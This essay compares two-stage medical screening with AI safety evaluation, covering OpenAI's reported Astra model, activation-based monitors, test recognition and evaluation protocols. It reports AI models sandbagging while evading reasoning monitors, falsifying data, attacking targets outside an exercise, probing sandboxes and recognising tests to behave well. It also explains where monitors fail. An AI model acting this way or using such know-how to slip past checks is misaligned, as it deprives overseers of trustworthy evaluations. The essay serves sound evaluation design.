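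After two models in a row have exceeded the alert threshold, the alert provides little information about the next one. If every new model sets it off, its likelihood ratio is 1 and all the useful evidence must come from the follow-up. Raising the threshold would make the alert informative again but risk missing a dangerous model. When the Italian researchers raised the threshold on their sleep questionnaire from five points to eight, they could measure the loss of sensitivity because they had 76 confirmed patients. Developers have no comparable set of models confirmed to be above a critical level.

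Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels", a lower tier meant to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tier but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. This objection is strongest when the company moves an alert threshold, because it benefits from fewer alerts and also decides when they are unnecessary.

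### Acting before the flag is resolved

A sleep doctor can reasonably suggest removing sharp furniture from the bedroom based on a questionnaire, but should wait for the sleep recording before discussing Parkinson's disease, because that discussion would do more harm if the questionnaire's flag were wrong. If a precaution imposes a burden of 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 20 units, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that harm is above 5 per cent.

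Anthropic's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it had designed for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had.

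OpenAI did something similar with Astra in 2026, and in that case further testing later settled the question. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. To reach that level, a model must be able, without human guidance, either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI isolated the model's test environments, encrypted its weights more strongly, monitored everything it did with tools, and paused any work on it that did not yet meet the new standards.

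Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the definition. The company released the model on 3 September and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The response in August was milder than the one OpenAI's framework prescribes for a model known to be Critical. In that case, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A graded response like this makes it easier to act on weak evidence. If Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on part of its work and kept the stronger security.

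### When quick and thorough tests disagree

Astra's cyber results also show why a perfect score on a screening test can mislead. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

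OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Company experts then gave Astra a real browser and operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. An automated grader might have accepted this result, but the experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to attack the operating system.

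Such a test is much better at confirming a capability than at ruling one out. A working attack on the official release proves that the model can make one, whereas a failure might mean only that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats all its results as lower bounds on what the model can do. An overnight sleep recording is more useful for ruling out a disorder, since a night of normal paralysis during REM sleep is fairly good evidence against RBD.

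Two in-depth tests can also disagree. In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, had succeeded against targets they called hardened. The two teams may have used different targets or allowed different amounts of effort. A definition that refers to "many hardened" systems allows both readings, so treating Astra as Critical was the cautious choice.

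A quick test can also miss a difference between models. If two models had the same benchmark score but experts judged one model's work to be much better, no threshold on that score could separate them.

Using an automated judge instead of the experts might not reveal the difference either, because such judges tend to accept wrong answers they would also have given.

### Two-stage monitors on live traffic

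Tests before release cover only the situations that testers think of, so OpenAI also monitors what its models do in use. The volume of activity is enormous, so the first stage of monitoring must take little compute.

For Astra, a fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of several classifiers flags the message, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify responses against a list of threats and block the high-risk ones. Requiring only one flag makes the first stage more sensitive. Two classifiers that each catch 90 per cent of dangerous messages will together catch 99 per cent if their errors are independent, but only 90 per cent if they miss the same messages. OpenAI tries to reduce one such overlap by training the classifiers separately from the model's refusals of biological requests.

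Some of these classifiers read the model's activations. In higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer while the model is still writing it, and a separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

This reverses the order in sleep medicine, where instruments are the expensive stage. A language model already computes activations to produce an answer, and a small classifier can read them with little extra computation. A screen also needs less justification than a reference standard. The activation pattern only has to be present usually when harm is coming, provided a better check follows, and it matters less whether the pattern really is an intention to cause harm. However, OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model, whereas a sleep laboratory can use the same electrodes on everyone.

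OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar monitor for the company's internal training and testing. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the full history of the task. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety and security teams. Staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an unresolved flag is treated as a positive.

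OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The general formula for the cost per exchange is

cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2

Suppose reading activations takes 1 per cent as much compute as running the model, and a full investigation takes as much as running it. Investigating every exchange would double the compute used, while reading activations on every exchange and investigating 5 per cent of them would add 6 per cent.

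#### What the monitors catch and what they block

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2 and 99 per cent. These figures include both each model's own refusals and blocks by the monitors.

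When few requests are harmful, the change from Sol to Astra adds more wrong refusals than correct ones. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, Sol would refuse 66 harmful and 99 harmless ones, and Astra would refuse 83 harmful and 465 harmless ones. The share of refusals that are correct falls from 40 to 15 per cent. The change is worthwhile if one harmful answer could contribute to an epidemic, though 366 more legitimate questions go unanswered. Everyday traffic would probably produce fewer wrong refusals, because most of it has nothing to do with biology.

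OpenAI handles part of this problem by checking who is asking. Security staff use trial attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious. Under normal safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4 per cent of a set of requests to write such attacks, but it completes 92 per cent for organisations vetted through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Malicious requests are much less prevalent among vetted organisations, so a request for attack code from one of them warrants less suspicion.

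Flags for misbehaviour by the model itself are rarer still. OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor rate the results from 0 to 4 for severity. Astra received 34 level 3 flags and Sol received 73. Neither received a level 4 flag, which is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI says that, apart from staged tests, every level 4 flag so far has been a false positive. A person or a better test must resolve each of these false alarms.

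Comparing 34 flags with 73 assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching both models. OpenAI's tests found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's, and that monitors given both its reasoning and its actions also generally catch less. But if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor's sensitivity would have to be more than half lower for Astra to produce so few flags, and OpenAI reports no drop that large in ordinary work.

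### Models that recognise the test

Language models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and they could behave differently as a result. Attaching electrodes to a sleeping person's muscles, by contrast, doesn't make the muscles relax less.

In OpenAI's rerun of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's rate was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent.

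Good results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In one Apollo scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing period lasted only three days.

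OpenAI has some evidence that the improvement is real. When it excluded coding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks in which a model wrote about being tested, and Astra tends to write shorter reasoning.

A model's recognition that it may be in a test can also cause false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. A model that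 attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake is less dangerous than the 60 runs suggest. But AISI points out that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

The main danger in a two-stage design is that a model may recognise both stages as tests and behave well in both. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1,000 situations in real use, but in both the screen and the in-depth test it recognises 400 of them as tests and behaves well. In the other 600, the screen catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour and the in-depth test catches 95 per cent.

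- The screen flags 540 situations, and the in-depth test confirms 513 of them.
- An evaluator who also checks everything the screen missed finds 57 more.
- The screen's sensitivity seems to be 513 out of 570, or 90 per cent. It is really 540 out of 1,000, or 54 per cent.

Checking the negatives, the usual correction for verification bias, doesn't help here because the second test fails on the same 400 situations. An evaluator would need evidence from situations the model doesn't identify as tests, such as monitored real use.

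A model could also hide a capability by doing badly on purpose, as the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game did. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's deployed monitor, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model.

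Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI has not reported it hiding its abilities unprompted. But a model that hid its abilities unprompted could score below an indicative threshold and never receive a deep dive. If it did receive one, it could deliberately miss the browser flaw too. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who suspect sandbagging should find a way of testing that overcomes it or, failing that, assume the highest capability the model might plausibly have. The second option works only if something other than the test scores has made them suspicious.

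## Clinical frameworks proposed for AI, and a worked two-stage protocol

In 2026, several researchers with a background in medicine or public health proposed diagnostic layers, standard case reports and cohort studies for AI systems. Their work helps define a condition and record evidence for it. It doesn't supply the error rates a two-stage protocol needs, so most figures in the example below are assumptions.

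### Model Medicine's five layers

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) divides the assessment of a model into five layers: its internal workings, its behaviour, its operating environment (such as instructions, memory and tools), how these affect one another, and how they change over time. Jeong considers the first layer complete, the second partly developed and the other three conceptual.

The first layer uses Neural MRI, software that combines existing methods for reading a model's weights and activations into five "scans" named after kinds of medical imaging. Jeong tried it on three families of small open models, mostly with the prompt "The capital of France is". In one trial, Jeong disabled or altered one component at a time and counted how often the predicted next word changed. Training to follow instructions made the Gemma model more fragile. None of 30 alterations changed the original model's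 prediction, but 8 of 24 changed the prediction of the trained version. With the same kind of training, Llama went from 4 changes in 24 to 2, and Qwen stayed at 3.

Jeong concludes that a scan of the original model can predict whether such training will make it sturdier. But each of the three families gave a different outcome, and Jeong drew the rule from those same families, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Neural MRI also has no measured sensitivity or specificity for any unwanted behaviour, so it can't yet serve as a confirmatory test.

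A more basic problem, as Jeong acknowledges, is that nobody has normal ranges for models like the ones doctors have for blood pressure, which come from large samples of people. The scans showed that Gemma spreads its processing across all its layers, while Llama does most of it in the first two, so each looks abnormal if the other is the standard.

For the second layer, Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, profiled ten small models on four traits, using about 193 runs per model. One test put a model through five rounds of pressure to change an opinion. One model gave in on every topic and another never did. Jeong scored the answers automatically, with keyword counts and similar rules that no human checked, and calls the cut-offs between types provisional. Jeong also calls obeying formatting rules and giving in on opinions fully independent traits, because their correlation across nine models was 0.002.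 With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66.

### What twenty case reports can show

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the medical case report to AI models. Its 13 sections cover the model's identity and configuration, the findings, other possible explanations, treatment and follow-up. Jeong presents 20 cases. Eight rely on self-reports from one agent, Hazel_OC, eleven on partly controlled observations or published accounts, and one on a controlled experiment. No other research group has replicated any of them.

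Hazel_OC reported that it had received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous. It said it had never asked what the user meant and had interpreted only 54 per cent of the ambiguous instructions correctly. Jeong names this Clarification Aversion Syndrome. The evidence is the agent's own account, and such accounts have mostly matched models' behaviour poorly, though the fault may be real and common. Jeong acknowledges that four of the conditions found in Hazel_OC could be parts of a single condition.

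The controlled experiment is stronger. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. In ten matches without special instructions, they cooperated about 95 per cent of the time. Jeong then told one copy to win and be aggressive, and the other to be careful and never lose. Cooperation fell to about 20 per cent, although neither instruction mentioned betrayal. In chess, similar instructions made little difference. The experiment shows that a system prompt can reverse a model's behaviour in a simple game, but not that the model has a disorder.

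Case reports are useful for showing that something can happen. Jeong points out that doctors first recognised AIDS from reports of unusual infections in young men. But a case report can't show how common a condition is or how often a test for it is wrong, because it has no data on everyone else who might have been tested.

Jeong's two papers also rank evidence in conflicting ways. In *Model Medicine*, a behaviour seen only in a controlled experiment is a "vulnerability", the lowest of three levels, and a "confirmed disorder" requires harm in unrestricted use. Jeong added this rule after mistakenly classing Mistral 7B's sensitivity to its assigned persona as a disorder. In a simulated struggle for survival, the model survived 95 per cent of the time with one persona and 15 per cent with another. Jeong later compared this sensitivity to an irregular heartbeat that appears only on a treadmill.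 In *M-CARE*, however, a controlled experiment is the third of four levels, above a deployed agent's reports about itself. The first scale measures how close a finding is to real use and the second measures how well the researchers controlled the test, so evaluators should record both separately.

### Does the medical language treat models as people?

Jeong anticipates the charge of anthropomorphism and answers it in *Model Medicine* with "structural isomorphism". A doctor can't see a patient's liver and has to work from signs, symptoms and tests, and an engineer who can't see why a model makes things up has to work in much the same way. Jeong argues that because the two problems have the same structure, the same method suits both, whether or not a model is alive or conscious. *M-CARE* adds that terms such as "delusion" are analogies. In the case with that name, a model kept to its assigned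 role as a merchant despite 540 signals that contradicted it.

This is a good defence of the procedure, because ordering tests by cost and writing down other explanations requires no belief about a model's inner life. It is a weaker defence of the disease names. "Syndrome" suggests findings that occur together in many patients, and several of Jeong's syndromes come from one agent. "Asks no clarifying questions" would be a safer label than "Clarification Aversion Syndrome" and just as informative. Jeong also doesn't always respect the limit. *Model Medicine* describes an agent as having "what appeared to be genuine cognitive experiences", based on what the agent wrote about itself.

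As Jeong notes, researchers can also copy a model, treat one copy and leave the other alone. This gives evaluators a comparison that sleep clinics can't make with a patient.

### Following agents over time

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) studied agents the way epidemiologists study people, by following a defined group and counting what happened. They gave 200 agents, built on nine language models, the same 18 data-analysis tasks and logged every command. An agent counted as curious if it opened a file in its task folder that it didn't need, and as probing if it went further, for example by searching the rest of the system or trying something the environment blocked. Agents were curious in 23 per cent of tasks and probed in 18 per cent.

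Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing later in it, compared with agents that had never been curious (95 per cent interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and the agent's progress. In a second group of 106 agents that each did 20 tasks, those that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next answer wrong (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking, interval 0.67 to 0.98).

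The measurements are careful. Fixed rules scored the logs, a language model rated every task separately and agreed with the rules at least 97 per cent of the time, and a human reviewer agreed with them on all 50 tasks sampled from each group. But both associations are modest, and both intervals come close to 1, the value for no association. An odds ratio of 1.96 would raise an agent's chance of probing from, say, 15 per cent to about 26 per cent. Curiosity is therefore a risk factor, but much too weak to use as a screen by itself.

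Curiosity may not cause probing either. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent a quarter of probing if the link is causal, but a general tendency to explore could produce both. Curiosity also fell with experience, from 32 per cent of the first six tasks to 19 per cent of the rest, while probing stayed at 17 to 19 per cent. An evaluator who relied on curiosity as a warning sign would see fewer warnings over time and might wrongly conclude that the agents had become safer.

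### Defining the condition and the unit

The first step in a two-stage protocol is to write down the condition before choosing any tests. A usable definition might be that the model, working as a coding agent, tells users it has run tests that it did not run, in at least one task in 100. This specifies the behaviour, the setting and the rate, which the word "deception" alone does not. The rate determines how much testing is needed, since it takes about 300 tasks without seeing the behaviour to rule out a rate of one in 100.

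Jeong's *Model Medicine* contains two lists of four conditions that turn a trait into a disorder. One list requires harm, while the other instead requires the model to depart from its own baseline. A model that had misled users ever since its release could therefore have a disorder under the first list but not under the second.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as one subject. Jeong's prisoner's dilemma shows that the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions, so the unit should be a model with a fixed system prompt, tools, memory and settings. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer apply. One run also isn't enough to classify a unit. When Jiang and Colditz compared two agents built on the same model and doing the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19 per cent of pairs.

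### Five labels and what they permit

Sleep medicine mainly needs the labels "probable" and "definite", but AI evaluators also need one label for a flag that the second test contradicts and another for a flag that the second test doesn't settle.

| Label | Evidence | Decisions it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Score below the screen's threshold, after a real opportunity to show the behaviour | Normal release and monitoring, with a chance of selection for a random check |
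| Probable | Score at or above the threshold, with no in-depth test yet | An in-depth test, and precautions that are cheap and reversible |
| Definite | Positive in-depth test | Delaying release, retraining the model or warning users, with the expected error rate stated |
| Refuted | Positive screen, then a negative in-depth test | Lifting the precautions |
| Unresolved | An in-depth test that failed, gave conflicting results or was recognised by the model as a test | Keeping the precautions until a new test, with a date set for it |

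The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows why the condition attached to "negative" matters in practice. An automated auditor gave models tasks that included an unforced chance to weaken a control over themselves. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would do if they noticed. Evaluators should repeat such a test with a clearer opportunity before calling the result negative. Jeong takes a similar precaution in the temperament tests, checking that a model can do something before measuring whether it tends to.

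Counting unresolved flags as refuted would have cleared two people in the Tasmanian sleep study whose first recordings had failed and who turned out to have RBD. Evaluators may be tempted to count flags this way, especially when a release date is near.

### An example with 500 models

Suppose an evaluator screens 500 models for one hidden behaviour and gives an in-depth test to those the screen flags. Only one of the six inputs to this example is a measurement, and it comes from a different setting.

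| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 500 | Assumed |
| Share with the behaviour | 2% | Assumed |
| Sensitivity of the screen | 0.58 | Measured in AuditBench, borrowed as a stand-in |
| Specificity of the screen | 0.90 | Assumed |
| Sensitivity of the in-depth test | 0.90 | Assumed |
| Specificity of the in-depth test | 0.98 | Assumed |

The 0.58 is the success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent, using its best tool, at naming the planted behaviour. A screen might do better if it only has to raise suspicion, or worse if it is looking for behaviours that arose in ordinary training.

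The expected results, all calculated from these inputs, are:

| Group | Affected models | Clean models | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| Negative on the screen | 4.2 | 441 | 0.9% |
| Probable, before the in-depth test | 5.8 | 49 | 11% |
| Refuted by the in-depth test | 0.6 | 48 | 1.2% |
| Definite | 5.2 | 1.0 | 84% |

The screen flags about 55 models, of which 6 are affected. After the in-depth test, about 5 affected models and 1 clean one have a definite flag, so 84 per cent of definite flags are right. But the two tests miss nearly half of the affected models, mostly at the screen. A model whose flag was refuted is slightly more likely to be affected than one the screen never flagged (1.2 against 0.9 per cent), so a refuted flag is no reason to exempt a model from later checks.

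These figures are averages. With exactly ten affected models, an evaluation would usually confirm between 2 and 8 of them correctly. More than a third of such evaluations would produce no false definite flag.

Sleep medicine has the opposite problem at the first stage, where screening flags many people who don't have the disorder. The ten-item RBD questionnaire had a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 56 per cent against other sleep patients. A screen with those error rates would flag 225 of the 500 models. The same in-depth test would then confirm 8.6 of the 10 affected models and wrongly confirm 4.3 clean ones. This design misses few cases but needs four times as many in-depth tests as the AI example, which leaves many affected models undetected.

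The 84 per cent also depends heavily on the assumed specificity of the in-depth test. If that test wrongly flagged two of 100 clean models in a trial, its true specificity could still be as low as 93 per cent, and then only about 60 per cent of definite flags would be right. One backdoor detector wrongly flagged 25 per cent of clean models, and at that rate 30 per cent of definite flags would be right.

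The clean models in such a trial should include some with odd habits. Taylor and colleagues gave one clean model the same harmless habits as a sandbagging model, such as repeating the answer options in multiple-choice questions. A test that flags both models may be detecting the habits rather than the sandbagging.

### Choosing the screen's threshold

Evaluators should set the threshold before they see any results, by weighing the consequences of a miss against those of a false alarm. Suppose a looser threshold gave the screen a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70. The screen would flag 155 models, 100 more than before. The in-depth test would then confirm about two more affected models, but it would also wrongly give about two more clean models a definite flag. Each additional affected model found would require about 50 more in-depth tests and add about one false definite flag.

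That trade-off is probably not worthwhile for a tendency to flatter users. It could be well worthwhile for a tendency to sabotage safety research, provided the evaluator has the staff to run 155 in-depth tests. Otherwise, the looser threshold would just produce a queue of probable flags awaiting confirmation.

A threshold that suits a published statistic may be too strict for a screen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* graded each audit from 1 to 10 and counted grades of 7 or more, where a 7 or above meant the model had attempted or carried out a clear violation. An evaluator who wanted to miss few cases might also follow up grades of 5 and 6.

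### Adding a different screen

Another way to catch more cases is to run a second, different screen and follow up a model if either one flags it. If the second screen has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and their errors are independent, both screens miss 18 per cent of affected models (0.42 × 0.42), so together they catch 82 per cent. Both clear 81 per cent of clean models (0.90 × 0.90).

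Real screens tend to miss the same cases, so the calculation needs the correlation between the two tests among both the diseased and the healthy. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) sets this out for combining an AI reading of mammograms with a radiologist's. Nobody has measured either correlation for screens of AI models. A possible stand-in is 0.39, the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured between language models' errors on a different task, judging how two sentences relate. If that figure applied to both affected and clean models, the two screens would catch 73 per cent of the affected models and clear 85 per cent of the clean ones.

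The last four columns are calculated, and every row assumes the same in-depth test.

| Design | Status of the screening figures | In-depth tests | Affected models confirmed | Clean models wrongly confirmed | Correct definite flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | Sensitivity borrowed, specificity assumed | 55 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 84% |
| One screen, looser threshold | Both assumed | 155 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 71% |
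| Two screens, independent errors | As for one screen, independence assumed | 101 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 80% |
| Two screens, correlated errors | As for one screen, correlation borrowed | 83 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 81% |
| No screen | None needed | 500 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 48% |

Even with correlated errors, the second screen finds more than one extra affected model for 28 extra in-depth tests. That is more per extra test than the looser threshold finds, though the second screen also takes resources to run.

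Some AuditBench models were hard for almost every tool, and such differences in difficulty are enough to make tools miss the same models. Suppose two screens each matched the best tool's success rates, about 85 per cent on models trained on documents and 31 per cent on models trained on demonstrations, and their errors were otherwise independent. Together they would catch 75 per cent of affected models, rather than the 82 per cent expected if their errors were fully independent, and only 53 per cent of those trained on demonstrations.

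### Checking negatives and reporting the counts

An evaluator has to test some unflagged models in depth to learn how many the screen misses. In the original example, about 4 of the 445 unflagged models are affected. A random check of 50 would find none of them about two times in three. Even if the check finds none, the screen could still have missed nearly 30. A check this small can therefore expose a very poor screen but can't show that a screen is good.

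A positive result in this check would be right only about 30 per cent of the time, so the evaluator should call it "probable" until a different test confirms it.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) shows how much weighting can change the results of such a check, in a literature review that used a fixed rule to choose papers. Its single author compared the rule with an independent rater on a sample drawn from several groups of papers. In the raw sample, the rule had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 70.8 per cent. After weighting each group by its true size, the author estimated 93.8 and 52.1 per cent. The rule had still discarded an estimated 77 relevant papers, and the author relied on following citations to recover them.

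The final report should give counts for both stages, including unresolved flags and checks on negatives. In the example, it might list 500 models screened, 55 flagged and tested in depth, 6 confirmed, 49 refuted and none unresolved, with 50 of the 445 negatives checked and one of those found positive. The report should also state which error rates the evaluator measured, and on which models. A reader who thinks the behaviour is rarer than 2 per cent, or doubts the 0.98, can then redo the calculation.
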